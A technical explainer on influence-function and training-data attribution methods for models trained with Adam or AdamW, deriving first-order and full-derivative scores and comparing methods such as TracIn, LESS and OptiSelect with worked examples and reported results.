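# Influence-function approximations for training-data attribution under the Adam optimiser

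## What is estimated, and how Adam changes the weights

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples changed a model's behaviour. A researcher might use it to find which examples led a model to give a wrong answer or copy a passage. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for attribution in large language models, lists debugging, data selection and data valuation among the uses. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) adds copyright disputes and deciding how to pay people for their data.

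A training example's influence is usually defined counterfactually, as how differently the model would behave if that example had been missing from training. One could measure this by training again without the example. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces this procedure, known as leave-one-out, to work by the statisticians Cook and Weisberg in 1982, and notes that scoring all n examples in a training set requires training n + 1 models. This is feasible for a network that trains in seconds, but not for a language model that trains for weeks on millions of documents.

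So researchers estimate the answer with calculus, using quantities available from a single training run. Most of these estimates assume that the model was trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule. But most large models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each weight's step using a record of that weight's past gradients. In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat this mismatch as the main way an attribution formula departs from the training procedure it is supposed to describe.

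### The Taylor expansion

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers written θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the network does on example z, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over the training set. The query loss L(θ) is the same kind of measurement on the held-out example or behaviour whose origin the researcher is tracing. Many papers call it validation loss.

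The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which give how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. With a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, which is too many to store, so practical methods approximate it or use its product with a single vector. The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move at each training step.

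Now suppose the weights move from θ to θ + δ. The first-order Taylor expansion estimates the new loss as

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ

or, in words, the old loss plus each weight's slope times the distance that weight moved, summed over all weights. The second-order expansion adds a term for curvature, because the slopes themselves change along the way:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Both estimates are reliable only for small changes in the weights. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, its loss is θ⁴, and θ starts at 1. If θ falls by 0.1, the true loss is 0.656, the first-order estimate is 0.6 and the second-order estimate is 0.66. If θ falls by 0.5, the true loss is 0.0625, but the first-order estimate is −1, which is impossible because θ⁴ cannot be negative, and the second-order estimate is 0.5.

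In attribution, δ is the change in the weights when the example is removed from training. An estimate therefore needs both δ and its effect on the query loss. The expansion above gives that effect in the same way for any optimiser, so Adam changes only how δ is calculated.

### SGD, Adam and AdamW

Count training steps from t = 1, so that step t turns the weights θₜ₋₁ into θₜ. Each step uses a batch of B training examples, and gₜ is the average of their gradients:

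gₜ = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ₋₁), summed over the examples z in the batch

SGD then moves the weights against this average:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ gₜ

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) averages over the batch, as here, whereas Wang and colleagues take the sum, which only changes the scale of the learning rate. If one example z* is removed from the batch and the divisor B stays the same, the weights after that SGD step differ by exactly (ηₜ/B) ∇ℓ(z*; θₜ₋₁), which is the example's own gradient, scaled.

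Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight. All the operations below act on each weight separately. The first moment is a running mean of the gradient:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

and the second moment is a running mean of its square:

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

At the default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the average m, and its square has a weight of 0.001 in the average v. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the early steps. After the first step, v is only a thousandth of the squared gradient it is meant to estimate. Bias correction divides each average by a factor that compensates for this.

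m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)  and  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

Without bias correction, Adam's first step at the default settings would be about 3.2 times too large. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits this correction from Adam's update rule. The two versions become nearly the same only after a few thousand steps, which is longer than many fine-tuning runs last.

The weights then move by the ratio of the corrected averages:

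θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, keeps the quotient from becoming too large where v̂ is close to zero. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, prints ε inside the square root rather than outside it, which, taken literally, raises the smallest possible denominator from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴.

A preconditioner is a matrix that rescales the gradient before a step. Adam's is diagonal, with one entry 1/(√v̂ₜ + ε) per weight, so a weight whose gradients have been large takes a smaller step per unit of gradient. Kingma and Ba point out that, as a result, multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves the step unchanged (apart from ε), and that in ordinary conditions no weight moves much further than the learning rate in one step.

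AdamW adds weight decay, a slight shrinking of all weights towards zero at each step:

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The older practice, L2 regularisation, adds a multiple of the weights to the gradient instead. Under SGD this is equivalent to weight decay once the constant is rescaled, but Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the equivalence fails under Adam. Adam divides the penalty along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. AdamW applies the decay outside this division. This is convenient for attribution because the decay term contains no training gradient, so dropping an example from a step leaves that step's decay unchanged.

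Papers differ in how they scale the weight-decay coefficient λ and number the steps, so their formulas need care when combined. Loshchilov and Hutter multiply λ by the learning-rate schedule but not by the base learning rate, whereas the form above, which Deng and colleagues use, multiplies it by the full learning rate. At a base rate of 0.001, the same λ therefore gives a decay a thousand times weaker in the form above. Deng and colleagues also count steps from t = 0, so their bias corrections have the exponent t + 1. The algorithm is the same, but substituting t = 0 into Kingma and Ba's formulas leads to division by zero.

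### Three ground truths

Here, the influence score of an example is the estimated query loss without it minus the query loss with it. A positive score means that the example helped, since removing it would raise the loss. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* uses this sign, but the literature is inconsistent, sometimes even within one paper. Wang and colleagues define ordinary leave-one-out as the loss with the example minus the loss without it, and a page later define their own version with the opposite sign.

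A more serious disagreement concerns what the score should match. Papers use at least three different quantities as ground truth.

Retraining from scratch without the example is the oldest of them, and the least problematic for simple models. For neural networks, it is less clear what the comparison measures, because the loss has many minima and where a run ends up depends on its random starting point as well as its data. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) tested the classical influence function, which expands around the final weights, against such retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression but poorly for a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. The same scores for the perceptron did agree closely with the effect of removing the example while holding the network's predictions near their current values. *Studying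 Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives two reasons to expect trouble with the classical formulation in large networks: the Hessian may have no inverse, which leaves no unique answer, and training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum.

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out avoids comparing unrelated runs. It keeps the starting weights and the sequence of batches, deletes the example from one training step, replays everything after that step, and records the change in the final query loss. Hara and colleagues introduced the idea, but they delete the example from every step that used it. The two versions are the same when a run passes through the data only once. This target depends on when the example appeared. For instance, Wang and colleagues describe how an early document about quantum computing matters less to the final model if many later documents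 cover the same material. A classical influence function, by contrast, gives two identical documents the same score even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last.

Exact replay still takes a lot of computation because it needs one run per example. Hara and colleagues call it demanding even for about 100 examples. Deng and colleagues computed it for 200 examples on small image networks, but for only 50 on GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Its results also contain some error because arithmetic on graphics processors can vary slightly from run to run, though Deng and colleagues found this error to be relatively small.

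The target that takes the least compute is the change in query loss after one step. One makes a single update with the example and another without it, and compares the query loss immediately after each. Ding and colleagues use one-step Adam updates as their reference. For an example in the last batch, the one-step change equals trajectory-specific leave-one-out. For earlier examples the two differ, because the rest of training can amplify or undo the initial difference.

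Deng and colleagues' AdamW-based score ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps of training remained, but its rankings were less accurate for earlier batches. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 between their Adam-aware score and the one-step changes. This is strong evidence for a single step, but it does not guarantee similar accuracy for the final model, and even less so for a model retrained from scratch.

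Such comparisons often report Pearson or Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of estimated and true values fit a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks of the values, so it measures only how well the estimate orders the examples. Ding and colleagues mostly report Pearson, while Deng and colleagues mostly report Spearman, so their figures are not directly comparable.

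### What makes Adam harder

SGD's update is linear in each example's gradient, so the step for a batch is a sum of one term per example. The derivations for SGD rely on being able to remove one term without changing the others. This is not possible with Adam, because the current gradient affects both the numerator of the step, through m̂, and the denominator, through the square root of v̂, a moving average of squared gradients.

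The effect is clearest at the first step of training. At t = 1 the corrected averages are m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so each weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate η, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Suppose the batch gradient for some weight is 0.3 and one example contributes 0.2 of it. Without that example the gradient is 0.1, which has the same sign, so the step does not change. If another example contributes 0.4, the gradient without it is −0.1, and the weight moves up by η instead of down, a difference of 2η. Under SGD the differences would be 0.2η and 0.4η. A derivative of Adam's step gives almost zero for both examples, which is right for the first but misses the 2η change for the second. The effect is weaker at later steps, because most of both averages then comes from earlier batches.

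Liu and colleagues' library can compute, for each example, the direction Adam would take from its current state if that example alone supplied the gradient. The average of these directions over a batch is generally not the direction of Adam's batch step, although the equivalent average would be under SGD. At Adam's first step, for instance, each example's direction is close to +1 or −1 for each weight, however large or small the example's gradient.

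Removing an example at step t also changes m and v, which changes later steps even if every later gradient stays the same. At Adam's default settings, the effect on m falls to a tenth of its initial size after about 22 steps, but the effect on v takes about 2,300. An estimate for a whole run therefore has to carry the derivative through both moments as well as through the weights.

A common shortcut, the SGD proxy, is to apply a score derived for SGD to a model trained with Adam. TracIn, a widely used 2020 method that sums products of gradients at saved checkpoints, omits the preconditioner entirely, as *OptiSelect* (2026) notes. The shortcut would be harmless if examples had much the same value under either optimiser. Ding and colleagues tested this by retraining on many random subsets of the data with each optimiser and estimating each example's average effect on the loss. The two sets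 of values had a Pearson correlation of 0.058. Noise in the estimates pushes the correlation towards zero, so the true agreement is probably higher, but the experiment gives no support for using an example's value under SGD in place of its value under Adam.

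## The first-order estimate for a single Adam step

For SGD, the simplest influence score comes from applying the first-order expansion to one training step. Suppose that step t trains on a single example z, so the weights move by −ηₜ∇ℓ(z; θₜ₋₁). The query loss then changes by

L(θₜ) − L(θₜ₋₁) ≈ −ηₜ ∇L(θₜ₋₁)·∇ℓ(z; θₜ₋₁)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive and the step lowers the query loss. Removing the example would undo this reduction, so its influence score is the first-order change in query loss with the sign reversed, ηₜ ∇L·∇ℓ(z). In a batch of B examples, each example's score is calculated from its own gradient and divided by B.

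TracIn adds up these scores over every step that used the example. Saving the weights at every step would take too much storage, so in practice the sum runs over a few checkpoints. The version Xia and colleagues restate uses one checkpoint per epoch (a full pass through the data) and multiplies each inner product by that epoch's average learning rate. They note that TracIn can only account for removing an example from one step at a time, not from the whole training procedure.

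### Replacing SGD's step with Adam's

Adam's step puts m̂ₜ in place of the gradient and multiplies it by the preconditioner, written Pₜ here. An example in the current batch enters m̂ₜ only through gₜ, which has a weight of (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵗ) there. The example contributes ∇ℓ(z)/B to gₜ. It also affects Pₜ, through v̂ₜ, but a frozen preconditioner ignores that. Removing the example then raises the query loss by about

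(ηₜ/B) × (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵗ) × ∇L·Pₜ∇ℓ(z)

The last factor is TracIn's inner product, with each weight's term divided by √v̂ₜ + ε for that weight. The middle factor is 1 at the first step and falls towards 0.1 at the default β₁, because Adam spreads the rest of the gradient's effect over later steps. All examples in a batch share this factor, so it doesn't change how they rank against each other, but it does affect comparisons between examples from different steps, such as step 1 and step 100.

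Dividing by √v̂ₜ can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose a model has two weights, the query gradient is (1, 1) and √v̂ₜ is (2, 0.1), so past gradients were twenty times larger on the first weight than on the second. Example A has gradient (2, 0.1) and example B has gradient (0.5, 0.4). The SGD inner products are 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 for A and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for B. With the frozen preconditioner, A scores 2/2 + 0.1/0.1 = 2 and B scores 0.5/2 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.25.

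A has the higher SGD score because of its large gradient on the first weight, but Adam takes small steps per unit of gradient there. B's gradient on the second weight is four times the usual size for that weight, and Adam turns it into a large step.

### Momentum from earlier batches

LESS, the data-selection method of Xia and colleagues, starts from a slightly different quantity. It uses ∇L·Γ(z), where Γ(z) is the whole step, per unit of learning rate, that Adam would take if z alone supplied the next gradient. With a frozen preconditioner,

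Γ(z) = Pₜ (β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) ∇ℓ(z)) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

The term in mₜ₋₁ is momentum from earlier batches, to which z did not contribute. An example with zero gradient would still get a score from this term, even though removing the example would change nothing.

If the score is an inner product, this does not affect the ranking. For a given query, the inherited term adds the same amount to every candidate. Take A and B again, late enough in training for bias correction to be negligible, and suppose that mₜ₋₁ is (2, 0). The examples' own contributions are 0.2 and 0.425, and the inherited momentum adds 0.9 to each, giving 1.1 and 1.325. (Xia and colleagues also let the candidate's gradient into v, so in LESS the shift varies slightly between candidates.)

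But LESS computes its final score with cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors. The length of Γ(z) depends on both the inherited momentum and the example's own gradient, so the inherited part no longer cancels out of the comparison. The table gives the scores of A and B under each measure.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product, raw gradients | 2.1 | 0.9 |
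| Inner product, preconditioned | 2 | 4.25 |
| Cosine, raw gradients | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Cosine, preconditioned | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cosine, preconditioned, with inherited momentum (2, 0) | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Cosine, preconditioned, with inherited momentum (0, 0.1) | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Without inherited momentum, A has the higher preconditioned cosine because its rescaled gradient, (1, 1), points exactly along the query gradient. With inherited momentum of (2, 0), B scores higher because its large movement on the second weight balances the inherited movement on the first. With momentum of (0, 0.1), A scores higher again. The ranking of the two examples therefore depends on earlier batches that may have contained neither of them.

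Cosine similarity also discards the size of the step, so it no longer estimates a change in loss. By the first-order estimate, B lowers the query loss by more than twice as much as A, yet B has the lower preconditioned cosine when there is no inherited momentum.

### Why LESS uses cosine similarity and a warm-up run

Xia and colleagues chose the cosine because inner products favour examples with short responses. LESS selects data for instruction tuning, in which a language model trains on pairs of instructions and responses. The gradient of each pair is an average over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, and Xia and colleagues found that this average is smaller for longer responses.

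When Xia and colleagues selected data by inner product, the chosen examples averaged 11 to 20 tokens, depending on the target task, compared with 105 for a random selection. On two of three benchmarks, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly selected data. Selection by cosine similarity beat random selection on all three, with average lengths between 15 and 101 tokens. Adam's preconditioner does not solve the length problem by itself, because it divides every example's gradient by the same numbers. The researchers found that Γ also gets smaller as responses get longer.

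The Adam score needs values of m and v, which come from a training run, but the score is used to choose the data for that run. LESS therefore gets m and v from a warm-up run. It trains on a random 5% of the candidate pool for four epochs, updating only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to an otherwise fixed model. It then computes Γ for every candidate at the end of each epoch, compresses the results by random projection, and adds up the cosines weighted by the average learning rate. The moments used in the score will therefore differ from those of the final run on the selected data.

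For a target task with several subtasks, LESS takes each candidate's highest score on any subtask and keeps the top 5% of the pool. Inherited momentum can also affect the selection through this maximum, and would do so even if the scores were inner products. Each subtask has its own query gradient, so the constant shift would be larger for some subtasks than for others, and candidates that suit the subtasks with larger shifts would move up.

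Xia and colleagues tested the warm-up on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Selecting data with the original model's gradients gave an average benchmark score of 46.2, about the same as random selection at 46.0. The standard warm-up raised the average to 49.3, and warming up on the whole pool raised it to 50.5. But the original model came without stored moments, so they had to use SGD scores for it. The 3.1-point gain from the standard warm-up therefore reflects both the warm-up itself and the switch to Adam scores.

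### How much the preconditioner helps data selection

A cleaner test in the same paper compares three scores after a warm-up on the whole pool: the SGD score, the Adam score, and a score that replaces Γ with the sign of each gradient entry. The sign score imitates Adam's behaviour at the very start of training. The benchmarks are MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TyDi QA (reading comprehension in several languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

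| Selection method | Average | MMLU | TyDi QA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam score | 50.5 | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 |
| SGD score | 49.7 | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 |
| Sign score | 47.8 | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 |
| Random | 46.0 | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |

The Adam score has the best average, but the SGD score gives about four-fifths of the same improvement over random selection and does slightly better on TyDi QA. The Adam score's 0.8-point lead in the average may not be reliable. In a separate experiment on the size of the random projection, Xia and colleagues appear to have rerun the same Adam configuration with a single random seed, and its average was 49.7, the same as the SGD score's average here.

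The sign score does worst of the three. It ignores the relative sizes of gradient entries, which both of the others use. In the two-weight example, A and B have the same signs, so this score cannot separate them.

These results can be reconciled with the correlation of 0.058 that Ding and colleagues found between examples' values under SGD and under Adam. Ding and colleagues compared models trained with different optimisers, whereas the LESS experiment applies different formulas to gradients from one Adam-trained model. Picking the best 5% of a mixed pool is also easier than estimating each example's value, since much of the pool may have little to do with the target.

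More recent work also suggests that a score without Adam's preconditioner can be useful for selection. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) derive a score from the SGD inner product and approximate it using only forward passes. For each pair of query and training tokens, the simplest form of the score multiplies the similarity between the model's prediction errors on the two tokens by the similarity between its internal representations of their contexts. A fuller version adds a term for the layers below the output.

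They used the fuller version to choose 5% of the training questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned two small models on those questions. The models' accuracy was as follows.

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.610 | 0.295 |
| LESS | 0.587 | 0.301 |
| SGD-derived score | 0.636 | 0.313 |

This is evidence against the view that selection needs an Adam-aware score, but it does not show that the preconditioner is useless, because the two methods differ in more than the preconditioner. LESS compares normalised gradients of whole sequences, while Ren and colleagues add up interactions between individual tokens. They also give a preconditioned version of their formula, with the same frozen matrix P as above, and regard the changing optimiser state as the real difficulty.

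In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues tested whether the gradient features in LESS predict the query loss, comparing them with the model's hidden states and the output of a separate text-embedding model. For each type of feature, they sorted the candidates by distance from the query examples, divided them into ten groups, and trained Llama 2 on 500 examples from each group. The query loss rose consistently with distance only for the LESS features.

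A score built to predict loss should behave this way. Benchmark performance followed the distances less closely. In the nearest group, the text-embedding features outperformed LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher query loss. Random selection often matched the targeted methods as the budget grew towards 10,000 examples. Nayak and colleagues also found that LESS lost its advantage on benchmarks when they drew candidates from a different pool.

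LESS had similar trouble when Dai, Zhang and colleagues used it to select data for seven benchmarks at once (*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, 2025). With Llama 3 8B, LESS averaged 43.9 with 5% of the data, against 43.4 for random selection, but it was half a point behind random selection at both 10% and 15%. They attribute this to differences in scale between tasks. Influence scores were much higher on average for MMLU than for BBH, so taking the maximum over tasks selected too many examples for MMLU. Inherited momentum could contribute to this gap, since it raises scores on some tasks more than on others, but Dai and colleagues suggest response length as a possible cause.

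### Selecting data during pretraining

*OptiSelect* applies the frozen-preconditioner score while a model is training, so it needs no warm-up run. At each step, it draws twice as many candidates as the batch needs, computes a gradient for each, and trains on the half it selects by score. For AdamW, the score is the inner product of the query gradient with ∇ℓ(z)/(√v̂ + ε), minus a penalty for similarity to candidates already in the batch. All candidates at a step share v̂. The method leaves out inherited momentum because it adds the same shift for every candidate.

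It also sets the factor (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵗ) to one. This does not change a ranking by inner product alone, but the penalty contains the factor squared, so late in training at β₁ = 0.9 the simplification makes the penalty ten times larger relative to the benefit.

The experiments used a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 4.2 billion tokens, and one with 720 million parameters, trained on 14 billion. The query set consisted of 4,096 sequences from five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and its gradient was up to 1,000 steps old when used for scoring. With AdamW, selection reduced the loss on held-out questions from these benchmarks by 0.12 for the smaller model and 0.10 for the larger one. With Lion, an optimiser that keeps only the sign of each update, selection reduced the loss by 0.02 for the smaller model and increased it by 0.004 for the larger one.

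The most informative experiment used one optimiser to train the model and another to score the data. AdamW's score worked best whether the model was trained with AdamW or with D-Muon, a version of Muon, which transforms each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling individual entries. When D-Muon was the training optimiser, the plain SGD score also beat the one derived from Muon. So a score can select good data without matching the training optimiser, and success at selection is weak evidence that the score describes the training steps accurately. AdamW's score may work well in both cases because dividing by √v̂ gives more weight to rare gradient directions, which may be valuable whatever the optimiser.

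Each configuration had only one random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise. The selected runs also processed twice as many tokens as they trained on, and they did worse than ordinary training when both had processed the same number of tokens.

### Splitting Adam's step between parts of the gradient

Dropping inherited momentum makes sense for ranking candidates at one step, but it does not explain a whole update, most of which may come from earlier gradients. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, needed such an explanation. They asked why language models learn features of a text that do not help to predict the next token. Instead of training examples, they attributed these features to three parts of the training gradient:

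- The direct part comes from predicting the next token using the model's internal state at the current position.
- The pre-cached part comes from predicting later tokens, which can also draw on that state.
- The shared part comes from all computation that bypasses that state. It matters because the model uses the same weights at every position.

They replaced the query loss with the squared difference between a feature's value in the partly trained model and its value in the final model. The inner product of this squared difference's gradient with each part of a training step estimates how far that part moved the feature towards its final value.

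Under SGD the step is simply the sum of the three parts. To get the same property under Adam, they kept a separate first moment for each part c,

mₜ⁽ᶜ⁾ = β₁ mₜ₋₁⁽ᶜ⁾ + (1 − β₁) gₜ⁽ᶜ⁾

and divided all three by the same √v̂ₜ + ε, calculated from the full gradient. Because m is linear in the gradient, the three resulting steps add up exactly to Adam's step. Each part inherits only the momentum that it produced itself, which solves the problem in LESS. The cost is one extra set of averages, as large as the model, for each part. This is affordable for three parts of a gradient in a small model but not for every example in a large training set.

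Rofin and colleagues applied this to a six-layer model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They called a square useful if changing the colour of its piece would change the set of legal next moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
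| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part has no clear effect on useless squares, but the other two parts do. This would explain why the model represents these squares at all, though less accurately than useful ones. The results come from a single training run.

Rofin and colleagues checked the attributions with a second experiment. In small models trained on children's stories, the pre-cached part had much less influence than the direct part on features such as parts of speech. When they trained models with the pre-cached part blocked, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, but linear probes could still read the grammatical features from the models' internal states about as well as before. This result agrees with the scores for grammar, although it tests the whole method and not the Adam correction in particular.

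The split accounts for the step that Adam actually took. It does not predict the step Adam would have taken without one of the parts, because removing a part would change the shared denominator and therefore the steps assigned to the other two.

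## How one example changes the two moment estimates

An approximation that freezes the preconditioner accounts for an example's effect on the numerator of Adam's step but not on the denominator. Differentiating the whole step with respect to the batch gradient accounts for both.

### Differentiating the step

All of Adam's operations act on each weight separately, so it is enough to follow one weight. Let g be its batch gradient at step t, and write the step as −ηu, where u = m̂/(√v̂ + ε). After bias correction, each average is a weighted mean of its previous value and a new term:

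m̂ₜ = (1 − c₁) m̂ₜ₋₁ + c₁ g  and  v̂ₜ = (1 − c₂) v̂ₜ₋₁ + c₂ g²

with c₁ = (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and c₂ = (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₂ᵗ). If g rises by a small amount, m̂ rises by c₁ times that amount and √v̂ by c₂g/√v̂ times it. The quotient rule then gives

du/dg = c₁/(√v̂ + ε) − c₂ m̂ g / (√v̂ (√v̂ + ε)²)

Let g be the batch gradient for one weight. Adam subtracts ηu from that weight, where η is the learning rate and u depends on g. Suppose an example contributes a to g, where a is the example's gradient divided by the batch size. Without the example, the weight would end the step higher by about ηa × du/dg. Multiplying this by the query gradient and summing over all weights gives the example's influence score for the step.

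The first term is the frozen-preconditioner estimate, and the second comes from the change in the denominator. When m̂ and g have the same sign, a larger gradient raises the denominator as well as the numerator, which offsets part of the numerator's effect, so the frozen preconditioner overestimates the example's influence. If the batch gradient opposes the accumulated momentum, m̂ and g have opposite signs. The two terms then have the same sign, and the frozen preconditioner underestimates the influence.

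Deng and colleagues derive the same two terms in matrix form. Under SGD, shifting the weights after the step is equivalent to removing an example from the batch, but under Adam it is not. They therefore scale down the example's gradient inside the batch and differentiate with respect to the scaling. The line that combines the two terms omits the factors 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂. At Adam's default settings, this omission would make the first term ten times too large and the second a thousand times too large. Their algorithm includes both factors, so it is the safer version to copy.

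### The weight of the current gradient

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are the weights of the current batch in the two corrected averages.

| Step | c₁, β₁ = 0.9 | c₂, β₂ = 0.999 | c₂, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.0105 | 0.0503 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.0016 | 0.0500 |
| Late | 0.100 | 0.0010 | 0.0500 |

At β₂ = 0.999, c₂ is close to 1/t for about the first hundred steps, because v̂ is then nearly a plain average of all the squared gradients so far. Many fine-tuning runs end in this phase. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on 512 examples in batches of eight, which takes 64 steps. At step 64, c₂ was 0.016, sixteen times the value of 0.001 it approaches in long runs.

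How much the second term matters depends on c₂/c₁ and on how steady the gradient is. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains bias correction with a gradient that equals b at every step. With β₂ = 0.999, the uncorrected v then takes on the order of 1,000 steps to settle, while the corrected averages equal b and b² from the start. Substituting these values into the derivative gives (c₁ − c₂)/|b|, so late in training the second term cancels 1% of the first at β₂ = 0.999 and half of it at β₂ = 0.95.

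If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the two terms cancel completely at every step. The ratio m̂/√v̂ then cannot exceed 1 in size, and a constant gradient already keeps it at that limit, so a small change in one gradient has no first-order effect on the ratio. *Simplifying Adam* (Laing and Orvieto, 2025) describes β₁ = β₂ = 0.95 as close to the best setting for pretraining language models.

Real gradients are much noisier than a constant gradient. If a weight's gradients are independent between steps and average zero, the earlier ones contribute nothing on average to the product m̂g. The second term then cancels, on average, a fraction of about c₂ of the first term, which late in training is 0.1% at β₂ = 0.999 and 5% at β₂ = 0.95. Most weights probably fall between this case and the constant gradient.

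### The effect of bias correction

Kingma and Ba note that both corrections can be moved into the learning rate. Ignoring ε, the step is the uncorrected ratio m/√v multiplied by

ρₜ = √(1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ)

Like c₁, this factor is the same for every example in the batch, so it affects comparisons between steps but not rankings within a step. It also multiplies both terms of the derivative, so the second term cancels the same fraction of the first with or without bias correction.

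| Step | ρ, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 | ρ, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 | ρ, β₁ = β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a training run used bias correction at the default settings but the score leaves it out, the score is 6.5 times too large at step 10, 3.2 times too large at step 100 and still about 26% too large at step 1,000. A total over the run would therefore give too much credit to examples from early batches. The error is much smaller at β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, where the score stays within 10% of its bias-corrected value from step 6 onwards.

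Laing and Orvieto tested whether training needs bias correction by training language models with 160 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens, with and without it. When the learning rate rose gradually and then decayed, the best validation results were the same either way, although at the default settings the uncorrected version was more sensitive to the choice of learning rate. With a constant learning rate, dropping the correction worsened results at the default settings and improved them slightly at β₁ = β₂ = 0.95.

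They conclude that the correction amounts to a learning-rate schedule and recommend removing it from both optimisers and theory. An attribution score, however, has to include it if the training run used it, whether or not the correction improved the model.

### The first step

With ε = 0, Adam's first step (t = 1) depends only on the sign of the gradient, so the two terms of the derivative must cancel. Each has magnitude 1/|g|.

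Suppose the batch gradient is 0.5 and one example contributes 0.2 to that total. The full derivative correctly predicts that removing the example leaves the step unchanged, while the frozen-preconditioner approximation predicts a step 40% smaller.

If another example supplies 0.7, removing it flips the step's sign and changes the step by 2η. The frozen preconditioner predicts a change of 1.4η, which is too small but a reasonable estimate, while the full derivative still predicts no change.

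Removing one example from a batch of 64 would flip the sign of the batch gradient for about 4% of weights if the examples' gradients for each weight were independent and normally distributed around zero.

The cancellation happens because both averages start at zero, so the first gradient alone determines their values at the first step. It does not depend on bias correction, which only rescales that step. An example that leaves the first step unchanged can still affect later steps through m and v.

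Ding and colleagues tested how well a frozen preconditioner works early in training by comparing their fast score, which uses one, with the score before that simplification. For 50 random examples in the first ten steps, the Pearson correlation was 0.750 and the Spearman correlation was 0.846. In their main comparison, the Pearson correlation was 0.980. A lower correlation early in training fits the table of coefficients, because c₂/c₁ falls only from 1 to about 0.65 over the first ten steps at the default settings.

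Their derivation justifies the simplification differently. It expands the denominator around its previous value, which gives a correction proportional to the square of the example's gradient, and drops that correction as a higher-order term. This works if the example is the whole batch and its gradient is small. In a larger batch, removing the example changes g² by 2ga − a². The 2ga term is proportional to a, as is the change in the numerator, so the denominator's effect does not become relatively smaller as a shrinks.

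But the frozen preconditioner can still be accurate, for another reason. Ignoring ε, the second term as a fraction of the first is

(c₂/c₁) × u × g/√v̂

Ding and colleagues found that the median of u fell to around 0.01 after a short initial phase. For a weight with u at that median and a gradient of ordinary size, the second term late in training is about 0.01% of the first at β₂ = 0.999 and 0.5% at β₂ = 0.95. The second term is large enough to matter only for weights with steady gradients or sudden large ones.

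### A gradient spike late in training

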